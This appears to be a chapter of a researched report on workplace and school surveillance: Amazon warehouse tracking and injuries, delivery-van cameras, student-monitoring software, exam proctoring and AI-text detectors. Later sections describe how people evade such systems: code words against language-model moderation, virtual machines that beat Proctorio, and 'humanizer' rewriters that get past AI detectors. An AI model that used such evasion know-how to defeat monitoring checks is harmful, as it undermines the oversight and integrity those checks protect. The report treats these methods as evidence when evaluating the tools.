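Amazon's most impressive figure is a 75% drop, between 2019 and 2023, in injuries that kept people off work for a day or more. The table suggests that some of this drop came from giving injured people lighter work instead of sending them home. The two more serious kinds of injury combined fell by only about 5% from 2020 to 2024. Lighter work may be better for an injured worker than time at home on reduced income, but these injuries were not trivial, since the average lighter-work case in 2024 lasted about eight weeks.

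Amazon reports in its safety update for 2025 that its American warehouses recorded 16% fewer injuries per worker than a year earlier and 39% fewer than in 2019, while the rate of injuries causing time off work was flat over the year. These declines imply an overall rate of between 5 and 5.5 injuries per 100 workers, still well above the 3.7 that other warehouses recorded in 2024. Part of the improvement may reflect a wider trend, since the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Private industry nonfatal workplace injuries and illness down in 2025* reports a third consecutive annual fall across private industry.

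### Does the pace cause the injuries?

A high injury rate doesn't show that tracking is to blame. Lifting and twisting for ten hours would strain people's backs without a scanner.

One clue is that injuries rise when the pace of work does. In 2024, Amazon recorded 1,032 serious injuries in the week of its Prime Day sale, about a third more than in the week before. More people work longer hours during the sale, so a higher count does not prove a higher risk. But the Committee also saw internal reports in which sale weeks had by far the highest injury rates. Overtime and understaffing could explain some of the increase.

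For *Pain Points*, Gutelius and Pinto (2023), researchers at the University of Illinois Chicago, surveyed 1,484 Amazon warehouse workers in 42 states between April and August 2023. They recruited the workers through Facebook advertisements and weighted the answers to match the sex, race and ethnicity of Amazon's workforce.

| How often workers feel pressure to work faster | Have had an injury at Amazon | Feel burned out |
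|---|---|---|
| Never | 26% | 15% |
| Rarely | 28% | 23% |
| Sometimes | 38% | 45% |
| Always or most of the time | 53% | 78% |

This pattern would appear if pace caused injuries, but also if workers with physical problems, such as a bad knee, found an ordinary pace harder to keep up. People who have been hurt may also be more willing to fill in a survey about their working conditions. Among workers who said the job had harmed their physical health, 40% blamed Amazon's monitoring, 34% did not, and the rest were unsure. Of all respondents, 61% said they could meet their target without risking their health or safety.

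In March 2020, Amazon paused discipline for slow work because of the pandemic and gave workers more time off. An internal team, Project Soteria, concluded that both policies had lowered the risk of injury and asked to make them permanent. According to the Senate HELP Committee, senior leaders refused, partly out of concern for productivity. In the filings, the warehouse injury rate fell from 9.0 to 6.6 in 2020 and rose to 7.6 in 2021, which is consistent with Soteria's conclusion. But social distancing, a surge in orders and mass hiring also changed conditions in those years.

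Amazon replies that its economists found Soteria's methods flawed and that it never used the work. The Committee reports that a second internal team blamed the injuries on workers' "frailty" instead. The two sides also disagree about Project Elderwand, which in 2021 calculated how many repetitions a worker in one picking job could do in a shift before the risk of back injury rose. The Committee says that Amazon declined to impose the limit after testing its effect on customers, while Amazon says that the pilot showed the measure did not work.

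A 2021 citation from Washington State regulators, quoted by Gutelius and Pinto, alleged "a direct connection" between Amazon's monitoring and discipline systems and its workers' muscle and joint disorders. By Amazon's account, a judge heard six weeks of testimony from employees, ergonomists and other experts, ruled that the state had not shown the pace to be hazardous, and threw out the citations. The decision survived an appeal. The ruling does not prove that the pace was safe, but the judge had also heard evidence about Soteria, and the decision is a good reason not to treat the link as settled.

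Amazon's other, weaker argument is that speed can't be causing injuries, because its deliveries have become faster while injuries have fallen. But Amazon credits the faster deliveries to storing goods closer to customers, so they are little evidence of how fast each worker moves. The relevant comparison is between workers' pace and their injuries.

### Cameras in delivery vans

Most drivers of Amazon-branded vans work for small contracting firms, which Amazon calls delivery service partners. Cameras in the vans monitor for unsafe driving. Amazon says that drivers receive tips at delivery stops when the system detects such behaviour, and that it notifies the contractor if the behaviour continues. Unlike monitoring with the warehouse scanners, camera monitoring often involves AI, because software has to interpret the footage.

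The design is sensible in that a driver hears about a mistake before the employer does and has a chance to correct it. But the update gives no crash rates for vans with and without cameras, so it can't show whether the cameras make driving safer. Amazon's falling injury rate in the courier category doesn't show this either, because those filings mainly cover Amazon's own delivery sites and the drivers work for other firms. If contractors received cameras at different times, it would be easy to compare crash rates between those that had them and those that didn't yet.

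After electronic logging became mandatory, truck drivers kept to their hours but drove less safely. Cameras should prevent some of this unsafe driving. When a system records both deliveries and driving, hurried drivers have fewer ways to save time, but they can still cut their breaks. In 2023, three current or former drivers in Colorado brought a class action against Amazon, alleging excessive AI-assisted surveillance and delivery quotas that made it hard to take the breaks they needed. Scientific American quotes Michele Molè, an employment law researcher, as saying that drivers had to urinate in bottles. Amazon asked for arbitration, arguing that the drivers work for its contractors. The case was still going on in 2026, and no court had ruled on the drivers' claims.

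The contractors complicate enforcement as well as the lawsuit, because Amazon decides what the cameras look for but the contractor decides what happens to the driver. A contractor that fears losing its Amazon business might punish drivers for alerts that Amazon describes as coaching.

### The French fine

European law gave regulators a different route, through data protection rather than safety. The French data regulator, the CNIL, inspected Amazon's warehouses in November 2019 and fined the company €32 million in December 2023. It objected to three measures that Amazon drew from workers' handheld scanners:

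- An alert that Amazon called the "stow machine gun", for shelving two items less than 1.25 seconds apart.
- An idle-time measure, for scanners inactive for more than ten minutes.
- A "latency" measure, for gaps just before and after scheduled breaks.

Amazon appealed, and on 23 December 2025 France's highest administrative court, the Council of State, ruled that all three measures were lawful. According to PPC Land, which covers the marketing and data industries, the court found that the first measure exists to catch errors and does not force anyone to work at a particular speed. Unusually for a warehouse measure, it flags people for going too fast. The court accepted the idle-time measure because it does not count short pauses or legal breaks.

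But the court agreed with the regulator that Amazon had no good reason to keep every worker's quality and productivity figures for 31 days, and called this serious negligence. The court ruled that this and the failures Amazon did not dispute, such as not properly informing temporary workers about its privacy policy, justified a fine of €15 million. The Enforcement Tracker database now lists the reduced amount.

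Under the appeal ruling, a French employer may time its workers' scans but must justify how long it keeps the results. The original fine therefore does not show that European law forbids this kind of tracking, though many people cite it as proof. The ruling concerned privacy and did not address whether the measures raise injuries or improve work.

### Laws on quotas

By December 2024, four American states had passed laws requiring warehouse employers to tell workers about any quota and the penalty for missing it. A proposed federal law, the Warehouse Worker Protection Act, would also ban quotas that stop people using the toilet or following safety rules. According to Senator Markey's office (2024), he and three other senators introduced it in May 2024, and he introduced a bipartisan version that September.

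The clearest enforcement result is California's June 2024 fine of nearly $6 million against Amazon. Amazon answered that it has no "fixed quotas". The distinction matters because laws that require employers to disclose quotas are written for numbers the employer knows in advance. But if discipline depends on a worker's rank that week, nobody can know on Monday what speed will be enough by Friday. A law could instead require the employer to disclose how the ranking works, including any minimum below which discipline starts.

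In October, a coalition of labour and community groups called on New York's Department of Labor to investigate alleged safety violations at Amazon (Teamsters, *Coalition Demands New York Department of Labor Investigate Amazon Safety Violations*, 2026). Open Society Foundations' *How Union Members Organized to Hold Amazon Accountable* reports that union members at one warehouse have since won a state investigation. An investigation may end without any finding against the company, as Washington's case did.

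In August 2026, OSHA renewed its warehouse inspection programme for five years, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *OSHA Renews Warehouse Safety Emphasis Program and Expands Inspection Guidance* (2026). But its penalties are small. The Senate HELP Committee counted more than 50 violations in OSHA's citations to Amazon over two years, with proposed penalties totalling less than $300,000, or under $6,000 each on average.

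The inequality pF ≥ g applies to employers as well as workers, but tracking has made enforcement much stronger only against workers. A worker who stops scanning will almost certainly show up in the data and risks losing their job, while a company that sets an unsafe pace faces occasional inspections and a penalty it would hardly notice.

### What people do beyond the count

Scans are harder to fake than keystrokes because they record physical items being shelved. In that respect, the warehouse measures are closer to their purpose than Burger King's count of polite phrases. Scan counts don't show what happens to the parts of the job that earn no scans.

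Workers told the Committee that they regularly skipped safety steps, such as using a ladder properly or asking a colleague to help with a heavy box. Asking for help takes up two people's time to move one item. Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model predicts this neglect, whether or not workers resent the scanner. However, 64% of workers in the Chicago survey said that their safety was a high priority for the company.

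Managers have targets as well, and some seem to have broken Amazon's rules to meet them. Company policy forbids prizes for working faster, but the Committee collected notices of "power hours" and contests, some from 2024, in which workers could win prizes for speed. Amazon also offers workstation computer games that advance as people work. It says the games are voluntary and not meant to make anyone go faster, but it told managers through an internal auditing program that workers who use them become 20% more productive. Even if players are 20% more productive, the reason may be that faster workers are more likely to play.

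The 2020 pause in discipline partly tested whether people keep up their pace without penalties. Write-ups for slow work stopped while scanning continued. Managers then issued more write-ups for behaviour, attendance and safety, so some pressure remained. The leaders who refused to make the pause permanent evidently expected output to fall. If they were right, the pace depended on the threat of punishment, which makes it compliance in the sense used here.

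Workers volunteer some problems but are less forthcoming about their own injuries. Amazon says that more than 200,000 employees, or up to a fifth of its operations workforce, used Dragonfly, its tool for suggesting safety improvements, in 2025. But about a third of the injured workers in Gutelius and Pinto's survey had not reported their injury to anyone. Among those who gave a reason, just over half said the injury was not serious, a quarter feared negative consequences, and 9% did not want to spoil a clean safety record. Workers may see reporting an injury as riskier than suggesting a safety improvement.

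If fear keeps injuries out of the record, the official rate understates the harm, and it could fall because workers have become more afraid. Among survey respondents who had worked at Amazon for a year or less, 32% had been injured, compared with an official annual rate of 6.7 per 100 workers in 2022. The survey includes cuts and bruises that employers don't have to record, so the true gap must be smaller. Amazon says an OSHA investigation of its record-keeping found only small clerical errors.

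### The missing logs

Data that Amazon already collects could narrow most of these disputes. One worker gave the Committee a spreadsheet with thousands of entries on individual workers' speed and time on task at a single warehouse on a single day. Managers at more than 60 sites appear to use the same file. The Committee asked Amazon for more data on speed and injuries and says the company repeatedly refused.

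With scan logs and injury records for a few hundred warehouses, independent researchers could test whether the same worker is injured more often after fast weeks than after slow ones. They could also check whether pace fell when discipline stopped in 2020, and whether injuries fell most in the warehouses where pace fell. The logs might reveal tricks that interviews can't measure, such as choosing easy items or spacing out scans to avoid long gaps. If Amazon's critics are wrong, the company could use the same data to show it.

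Privacy rules make it harder for workers to show that the pace of work injured them. Strained tendons and worn joints develop over months, while the French ruling pushes employers to delete individual records within weeks. Deletion protects workers from managers searching old data for a reason to dismiss them, but it also destroys the evidence injured workers would need. Regulators could avoid this conflict by requiring firms to give an independent body a copy of the logs, with names removed, before deleting their own.

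## What has student-monitoring software changed in schools?

American schools use student activity monitoring to find both students who are breaking a rule and students who are in danger, whereas Amazon uses its scanners to find slow workers. An alert at a school can lead to a detention, a talk with a counsellor or a visit from the police. Schools usually justify the software by saying they hope to prevent suicides and shootings. But they also learn about danger when students tell an adult that they or a friend are in trouble, and schools could lose some of that information if the software made students more guarded.

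### What the software reads and who gets the alerts

The best-known products come from Gaggle, GoGuardian, Securly and Bark. Paige, Boudreaux and Ayer (2024), researchers at the American research organisation RAND, write in the Time essay *Schools Let AI Spy on Kids with Hopes of Preventing Suicide* that schools are using such software on millions of students. They describe programs that run in the background on school devices and accounts and flag signs that a student may be at risk of self-harm.

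THE Journal's *Nonprofit Groups Say ED Must Address Inequitable Harms* (2022) reports that, depending on the product, schools can view students' screens, record their searches and the sites they visit, and scan their messages and stored documents. Monitoring also covers school accounts that students open on their own devices, according to District Administration's summary of a RAND study, so a student who checks school email on a personal laptop at home can still be monitored. Securly now also flags what students type to AI chatbots, according to its *2.25 Million Student AI Conversations in 138 Days*.

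Unlike most of the systems in the workplace studies, these products use AI. Machine-learning algorithms look for signs of bullying, self-harm or suicide and alert school officials, according to Newsday. About 1,500 districts use Gaggle, according to Bryan and Lurye (2025) in *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’*. Gaggle's staff review flagged material before the company contacts the school.

The software keeps working when the school is closed. UC San Diego's *Study Finds That School-Based Online Surveillance Companies Monitor Students 24/7* reports the first detailed assessment of these companies, which found that they monitor students extensively both during and outside school hours. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a digital-rights organisation, asked teachers who receives after-hours alerts. Forty-eight per cent named another member of staff, 23% named the police or another public-safety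 body, 21% said they did, and 27% did not know.

Some districts send the police because nobody else is on duty at night. The Pitch's *Some Missouri schools use AI, digital tools to prevent suicides* reports that districts using GoGuardian's suicide-prevention product, Beacon, often rely on local officers to check on students. That may save a life when a student has just written a suicide note, but it also means that a family may first learn of an alert when an officer comes to the door. LAist reports that a ninth-grader's parent said the school contacted the police before telling her that the software had flagged something on her child's device.

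During the school day, teachers do much of the work of responding to alerts. In the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Hidden Harms* (2022), 65% of teachers at schools with monitoring said they had to follow up on at least some kinds of alert, but only 31% had received guidance on how to use the system.

### What students and teachers report

The Center for Democracy & Technology's newest survey, from the summer of 2025, covered national samples of 1,030 high-school students, 806 teachers and 1,018 parents. 89% of teachers and 87% of students said their school monitors students' online activity, but only 50% of parents did. Among teachers at schools with monitoring, 39% said it continues outside school hours and 29% said it extends to students' personal devices.

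The Center campaigns for limits on this software, and its figures are based on what people say happens at their school, not on school records. The table shows their 2024 answers about the consequences of monitoring. According to the Center, these consequences were no more common the following year.

| Consequence of monitoring, 2023-24 | Students: happened to me or another student | Teachers: happened to a student here |
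|---|---|---|
| Got in trouble for something done online | 45% | 49% |
| Got in trouble for reacting badly when confronted | 29% | 29% |
| Contacted by law enforcement | 20% | 24% |
| Outed as LGBTQ+ | 12% | 7% |

A fifth of students know of a case involving the police, but that doesn't mean a fifth have had a police visit themselves. Everyone in a school of 1,000 may hear about a single arrest, and all of them could then truthfully tick the box. The table shows how many people know of such cases, which matters for trust, but a school with one case can look the same in it as a school with fifty.

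The earlier editions suggest that police involvement has fallen. The share of teachers at schools with monitoring who said that police had contacted a student because of it fell from 44% in 2022 to 38% in 2023 and 24% in 2024. Over the same years, the share who said that a public-safety body receives after-hours alerts fell from 37% to 32% and then to 23%. Students' answers show no clear trend, at 22%, 26% and 20%. The questions and the mix of teachers changed somewhat between years.

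In 2022, teachers also reported that schools used the software more for discipline than for care. Seventy-eight per cent said it had flagged students for breaking school rules, and 54% said it had led to a referral to a counsellor, therapist or social worker. The difference could reflect a preference for punishment, but students also break rules far more often than they have a crisis, so even a school that responded perfectly to both would give more detentions than referrals.

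### Why most alerts can be wrong

Students in serious danger are rare, so software that searches for them among thousands of others will produce a lot of false alarms. Suppose 20 of a district's 10,000 students are in real danger in a given month, and the software catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

| | In real danger | Not in danger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 20 | 9,980 | 10,000 |
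| Flagged | 18 | about 100 | about 118 |
| Not flagged | 2 | about 9,880 | about 9,882 |

Only 18 of the 118 alerts, or 15%, concern a student in danger, even though the software wrongly flags only 1% of safe students. For half the alerts to be right, it could wrongly flag only about one safe student in 550. If a random 1% of safe students set off the software each month, about 860 of them, or 9%, would do so at least once in a nine-month school year. In practice, the software would probably flag the same students repeatedly, such as those who write dark fiction.

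A human reviewer can greatly increase the share of alerts that are real. If the reviewer correctly dismisses 80 of the 100 false alerts and keeps all 18 true ones, almost half of the alerts that reach the school are real. But to do this, the reviewer has to read the private writing of about 100 students who were never in danger.

Monitoring companies don't disclose their real error rates, so outsiders learn them only from schools that keep their own count. One such district, in Lawrence, Kansas, received more than 1,200 alerts from Gaggle in ten months, and school officials judged almost two-thirds to be non-issues, according to an Associated Press analysis carried by Sentinel Colorado. Homework triggered more than 200 of the false alarms. In one case, administrators summoned members of a photography class because Gaggle had supposedly detected nudity in their pictures.

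One real alert in three is better than the 15% in the example, but the two figures measure different things. A district may count an alert as a real issue if it reveals bullying or a crude message, which are both much more common than a threat to someone's life.

In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, or about one for every seven alerts, according to WUSF's *Students have been called to the office — and even arrested* (2025). The students were held under the Baker Act, a state law that allows involuntary psychiatric examination. Some of them may be alive because of an alert, while others may have been put in a locked ward over an offhand remark, as critics of the practice fear. The number in each group can't be determined from the total, or even from a record of the diagnoses, because nobody knows what would have happened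 to these students without the alerts.

An alert can also end badly when the software detects correctly. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, describes arrests that followed misread jokes and private conversations. A 13-year-old girl in Tennessee made an offensive joke in an online chat after friends teased her about her tan and called her Mexican, and she was arrested before the morning was over. Her mother says she was interrogated, strip-searched, and held overnight in a jail cell, according to the Associated Press' *Schools are using AI surveillance to protect students*. The software correctly flagged the words as offensive, but adults decided that they called for an arrest, and a more accurate detector would have flagged the same message.

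### Do these products save lives?

GoGuardian says its Beacon software has protected nearly 20,000 students from physical harm since 2020, and that youth suicide rates are 26% lower in counties that use GoGuardian's software, according to The Pitch. In Neosho, Missouri, an average of two students a year died by suicide before the district adopted Beacon. That number has since fallen to zero, which the company attributes to the district's efforts using Beacon.

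The Neosho figures are encouraging, but they are weak evidence that the software prevented suicides. Two suicides a year is very high for a small-town district, and schools tend to buy such products after a bad period, which would often be followed by a better one anyway. Even if the underlying risk had stayed at two deaths a year, about one year in seven would pass without a death by chance. Three such years in a row would happen by chance only about one time in 400, but a district that buys the software in response to a crisis is likely to try other things as well.

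The 26% figure compares counties that chose the software with counties that did not. Counties that buy it may be richer or have more counsellors, and their rates may already have been lower. The claim about the 20,000 students depends on knowing what each of them would have done without an alert.

A convincing test would be hard because suicide is rare. Suppose that 10 in every 100,000 students die by suicide each year and that the software cuts this by 26%. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting the effect, researchers would need to follow about 2 million students with the software and 2 million without it for a year. The companies know when each district started using the software, and states record deaths, so researchers could compare districts that adopted it at different times, as Pierce and his colleagues did with restaurants. They could use a smaller sample if they measured emergency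 treatment for self-harm, which is much more common than suicide. The same study should count police visits and involuntary hospitalisations, since these are harms of the software as well as signs that it is in use.

The digital-rights group EFF says no comprehensive or independent study has linked the software to better student safety. The UC San Diego study doesn't provide that evidence because it examined the companies' services, not what happened to students. EFF also says RAND found that the software may do more harm than good, but RAND's own summary doesn't go that far. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Student Activity Monitoring for Suicide Risk* (2024), the version RAND published in its health journal, says there is limited understanding of how the programs work and how schools use them.

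RAND's researchers interviewed parents, advocates and some school staff. They concluded that the software could be one useful way to prevent suicide, but interviewees worried about students' data, weak oversight and the lack of research on accuracy, according to K-12 Dive. Interviews like these can show how schools handle late-night alerts, but not whether the software prevents suicides.

### The Lawrence lawsuit

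The most detailed account of how monitoring affects a school comes from a court case, so it mostly reflects one side's claims. According to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district ceases its use of student-monitoring software Gaggle*, the district signed a $162,000 contract with Gaggle in 2023 and began using the software that November. Editors of The Budget, the Lawrence High School newspaper, objected that it could read their notes and confidential material from sources. They negotiated with administrators for months, and in April 2024 the district agreed to exempt student journalists. The students allege that it never honoured the exemption.

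That May, they formally demanded that the district stop the monitoring. The district refused in June, and the school board renewed the contract in July. In August 2025, nine current and former students sued, claiming that the monitoring violated their privacy and press freedom. According to The Budget (2025), their complaint cites art and journalism that Gaggle flagged and the district seized. They sued under the First Amendment, which protects speech and the press, and the Fourth, which limits searches. The judge refused to issue an emergency order that month. The district denies violating students' rights.

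The district then asked the court to dismiss the case, partly because it had stopped using Gaggle. It did not tell the court that it had moved to ManagedMethods, whose software monitors the same kinds of devices, files, emails and accounts, according to Smith in *School District Seeks Dismissal of Spying Suit*. When the student journalists asked for records about the switch, they waited months for a proper answer. In June 2026, the judge ruled that the district had not acted in good faith over these requests, the Lawrence Journal-World reports. The district must pay the students about $113,000 in legal costs, roughly 70% of the price of the Gaggle contract.

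The ruling concerns public records and leaves open whether the monitoring itself was lawful. A jury is due to hear that question in January 2027, according to *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit* (Schneider, 2026). Whatever the jury decides, the students told the adults in charge about the problem and tried to negotiate, which is what a school should hope for when a rule has a flaw. By their account, the district broke a promise to them and brought in a replacement without announcing it.

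### What students hold back

In the Center's 2022 survey, 78% of students at monitored schools agreed that monitoring made them more careful about what they searched for online, and 48% agreed that they did not share their true thoughts or ideas. Among students with learning differences, that second share was 60%. The overall share had fallen from 58% a year earlier, perhaps because students were getting used to the software or had returned to classrooms after the pandemic. Only 348 students answered these questions in 2022.

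More careful searching can be good when it means fewer searches for pornography in class. But a student who wants to know whether their drinking is a problem may also avoid searching for it. In the same survey, 66% of teachers thought that monitored students were less likely to visit sites that might help them, such as those on mental health. This is the teachers' opinion, since they can't observe the searches students don't make.

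Students probably learn more about the software from its mistakes than from any consent form. In the example district, a student who gets called in has an 85% chance of having done nothing to warrant it, and will probably tell friends. In interviews by the Center for Democracy & Technology (2023), the parent of a twelfth-grader said that after such an incident the boy was humiliated and afraid to type anything. Several parents said alerts about students' personal lives had reached other students, in some cases the whole class. Newsday reports that journalists who had filed a records request also received access by mistake to almost 3,500 sensitive student documents, which anyone with the link could read.

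Most students accept monitoring for some purposes. In 2022, 78% were comfortable with it when there was an urgent need to keep others safe, and 66% when it was used to find out whether a student was in a mental health crisis. When no purpose was stated, 63% were comfortable with it in 2022 and 49% in 2024. Tyler's research on legitimacy offers a reason. Students who accept monitoring as a safety measure may stop accepting it when they see it used to enforce school rules.

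### Getting around it

A student who doesn't want the school to read a message can send it from a phone with a private account. In the Center's latest survey, 59% of teachers said their school had banned phones during the school day, which makes this harder in class but not in the evening. In 2024, 62% of students at schools that block websites said that students there used workarounds, and 75% of teachers agreed. Filtering is different from monitoring, but students can avoid both by using a private device.

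Students seem to talk to AI mostly outside Securly's monitoring. Securly's 2.25 million chatbot conversations came from 1,454 districts over 138 days, or about 11 per district per day. An average American district has several thousand students, and 70% of students in the Center's 2024 survey had used generative AI. Some of the districts may have joined partway through, and many may block chatbots, either of which would lower the average.

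Students could also evade monitoring in school documents by using code words, as people do on social media when they write "unalive" for "kill" to get past moderators. A language model can learn a popular code word quickly and can often work out an unfamiliar one from the rest of the sentence. It is much less likely to interpret a private joke between two friends correctly.

Evasion harms the software's accuracy disproportionately because the students with the most to hide have the strongest reason to evade it. Suppose that 10 of the 20 students in danger keep everything worrying on their phones. The software now finds 9 of the 20, while false alerts stay at about 100 because students who write something like a gloomy poem see no reason to hide it. The share of alerts that are right drops from 15% to 8%. Administrators would see almost as many alerts as before and couldn't tell from them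 that accuracy had fallen.

### Cameras that look for attention

Some schools have tried to monitor students' attention. In 2018 a high school in Hangzhou, in eastern China, installed cameras above the blackboard that scanned the class every 30 seconds. AI sorted students' expressions into types such as happy, angry or surprised, recorded whether they were reading, writing or slumped on the desk, and alerted the teacher to students who seemed distracted. According to news reports at the time, one student said the cameras felt like a pair of eyes always on them, and that they no longer dared to let their mind wander.

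A student in that position may really listen more, which is what the school wanted. But the cameras record only faces and posture, and a student can look at the board and nod while thinking about lunch. Someone who understands the lesson and stares out of the window to think it over would score worse. This is the cashier muttering "thank you" again, except that pretending to pay attention takes some attention, so the act could leave a student with less of it for the lesson. The school would need test results from comparable classes with and without cameras to know which effect was larger. (The software that watches students for cheating during exams raises a different problem, since there the conduct is a breach of a rule and not a state of mind.)

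### Do students become readier to ask for help?

If monitoring made students more cooperative, they would go to adults more often on their own, about themselves or a friend. There is no good direct measurement of this, and what indirect evidence there is suggests otherwise. Students who hide their thoughts from a school's computer won't necessarily share them with its counsellor. Some might still tell a trusted teacher "I want to die" when they would never type it on a school laptop, but the software would have no effect on that.

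Alerts do bring help to some students. In the 2022 survey, a third of students at monitored schools said an adult had contacted them or someone they knew about their mental health because of something the software had picked up. That contact may matter a great deal to a student who would never have asked for help, even if it involved no cooperation. But a district shouldn't count these contacts as proof that its students trust it, because the school started them.

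Districts could test fairly cheaply whether monitoring software discourages students from coming forward. Most already know how many students visit a counsellor without being sent, and many run tip lines where students can report a worry about a friend. If a group of districts adopted the software in random order, researchers could compare those numbers between the early districts and those still waiting. They could also ask half of the early districts to promise, and ensure, that alerts would never lead to punishment except for threats to others. If students came forward more often in those districts than in the other early districts, discipline would be the deterrent, and schools could keep the alerts but stop using them to punish students. If students in both early groups came forward less often than students in the waiting districts, the monitoring itself would be the deterrent.

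## Does watching exams and checking essays make students honest?

Many schools and universities now use AI to check that students did the work they are graded on. They watch students through their laptops during exams at home and scan essays for signs that a chatbot wrote them. Unlike software that looks for students in danger, these tools look for people who are trying to avoid detection. Students who cheat are likely to adapt to the tools, and some students who don't cheat have adapted too.

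### Watching an exam through a laptop

Remote proctoring software records a student by webcam and microphone and usually restricts what else their computer can do. Proctorio, a widely used product, runs in the browser and registers events such as pasting text, leaving the exam page, a loud noise, unusual head or eye movement, a second face or an empty chair. The teacher sets the weight of each kind of event, and the software combines them into a suspicion level from 0 to 100. By default, 60 or more counts as high. Proctorio also flags behaviour that differs from the group's average, so cheating could look normal if most of the class did it the same way. The teacher can check the recording before accusing anyone.

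For *On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio* (2021), Bergmans, Bouali and colleagues paid 30 computer science students at the University of Twente in the Netherlands to take a mock exam. They asked six to cheat however they liked, five to act nervously and 19 to behave as usual. Several cheaters took the exam inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs in a window, and looked up answers outside it. Others got help from friends by voice call or phone.

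Proctorio's automatic analysis caught none of the six cheaters. It didn't flag any honest students either, but no student's suspicion level went above 51 on the default settings. Staff who reviewed the recordings without knowing the students' roles caught one cheater and wrongly suspected one honest student. The researchers then tried to design settings that would expose each cheater, but couldn't for three of them.

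Human review added little, partly because reviewers relied on the software. They found watching whole recordings so boring that they all switched to clicking on the moments Proctorio had highlighted. A laptop camera also can't show a phone or notes held below the chest.

Six cheaters are too few for a precise estimate. Software that caught 39% of such students would still miss all six about one time in 20. These cheaters were also unusually hard to catch, since they had technical skills, could plan together and weren't nervous about a grade. Bergmans and colleagues accept that proctoring prevents casual cheating, such as two students openly working side by side. Most of the 30 students believed that proctoring would prevent cheating, and the researchers compare it to a placebo. It should deter less once students learn how little it detects.

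### What a drop in scores means

Students often score lower when software proctors them. Dendir and Maxwell (2020), in *Cheating in online courses*, found that average scores fell by 10 to 20% in two courses after they began recording high-stakes exams by webcam in 2018. Alessio, Malay and colleagues (2017), in *Examining the Effect of Proctoring on Online Test Scores*, compared sections of an online medical terminology course with 147 students. According to Bergmans and colleagues' summary, unproctored students scored 14% higher and took twice as long. Neither comparison shows how much AI flagging adds to a plain recording.

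Some of these gaps probably come from cheating, but we can't tell from them how many students cheated. Suppose cheating raises the unproctored group's average by 14 points on a 100-point test. If looking up answers adds 20 points to a student's score, 70% of the group cheated, but if it adds 28 points, only half did.

Proctoring may also lower the scores of honest students. Hylton and colleagues, whose experiment Bergmans and colleagues summarise, found that unproctored students scored only 3% higher and attributed the difference to anxiety among proctored students. In a study of 631 students, Woldeab and Brothen (2019) found that those prone to test anxiety scored lower on exams, especially under online proctoring. If anxiety lowered every proctored score in the example by 3 points, only 11 points of the gap would be left to attribute to cheating, and the 70% would become 55%. But the gap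 also leaves out successful cheating under proctoring, which most of the Twente cheaters managed.

The study designs also raise doubts. Fendler, Beard and Godbey argue that most research of this kind uses small samples or compares exams after the fact. The sections in the medical terminology course had students from different majors, who might have scored differently even under the same conditions.

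Cagala, Glogowsky and Rincke (2024), in *Detecting and Preventing Cheating in Exams*, compared the multiple-choice answers of students sitting next to each other with those of students sitting apart. Under ordinary supervision, at least 7.7% of neighbouring pairs had copied. Close monitoring in the exam room, without AI, eliminated the copying. This is strong evidence that supervision can stop a visible kind of cheating while students are being watched, but it doesn't show what the same students would do on a take-home essay.

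### How a score becomes an accusation

An AI-text detector scores text, often from 0 to 1, with higher scores for text that looks more like a model's. Some detectors, such as GPTZero, rely on how predictable the words are and how much that predictability varies, while Pangram is a classifier trained on examples of human and AI writing. The user picks a threshold, such as 0.5, and treats any text that scores at or above it as AI writing. Jabarian and Imas (2025) explain in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* that raising the threshold flags fewer honest writers but misses more AI text. Moorhouse and Jia (2026) report in *Universities must help shut down the illicit AI detection economy* that some universities now set scores above which disciplinary action may follow.

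Early detectors of AI writing deserved their bad reputation. *Group-Differentiated Discourse on Generative AI in High School Education* (2026) reports that, in 2023, researchers found these detectors flagged over 60% of English-test essays by non-native speakers but less than 10% of essays by native speakers. The best current products do much better. The research group Epoch AI tested the versions available in June 2026 on 495 passages that well-known authors wrote before ChatGPT, and on new passages by leading models.

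| Share of passages misjudged | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human writing | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| AI writing from a simple prompt | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| AI writing that imitates a particular author | 10% | 11% | 18% |
| The same, scientific writing only | 25% | 24% | 29% |

Admissions essays provide evidence closer to student work. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran GPTZero on nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme in public policy. It flagged almost no essays from the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT could have had much effect, and the researchers found no sign that it wrongly flagged international applicants more often than others.

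Even a tiny error rate matters when a university scans everything, for the same reason that most alerts about students in danger can be wrong. A detector that makes no mistakes in 495 passages could still have a true error rate of up to about 0.6%, which would mean 1,200 false flags in 200,000 honest essays. A university could also choose a bad detector. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 detectors on manuscripts by non-native English writers, before and after professional editing. The share of human-written texts flagged ranged from 0% to 100% across detectors, and the same edits raised some detectors' scores and lowered others'.

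### Honest editors and successful cheats

An AI detector responds to wording and can't show who had the ideas. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had a language model improve the prose of published abstracts from 2013 to 2015, which no chatbot could have written. At a threshold of 0.5, Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the originals, but Pangram flagged 64% of the improved versions and GPTZero flagged 38%.

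The researchers then put the AI-written versions through Undetectable AI, one of the "humanizers" that rewrite text to get past detectors. Both detectors missed at least 96% of the rewritten texts. If a school allows AI for polishing, a student who follows the rule could therefore be more likely to be accused than one who has a chatbot write the whole essay and then disguises it. The experiment probably overstates the risk from polishing, because the model could do more than correct grammar. The texts were also abstracts, not student essays.

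Jabarian and Imas got a different result in 2025 with another rewriting tool, StealthGPT. Pangram caught nearly all the longer rewritten passages, while GPTZero missed about half or more in most cases. The results may differ because the studies used different tools and versions, and both detectors and rewriters change often.

Rewriting AI text to evade detectors can introduce factual errors. *Humanized but Still True?* (2026) audited tools that do this and found that the two least successful at evasion altered facts in 55% and 45% of documents. But an open model preserved about 96% to 97% of the factual details it was given, and about three-quarters of its rewrites got past a set of mostly open-source detectors.

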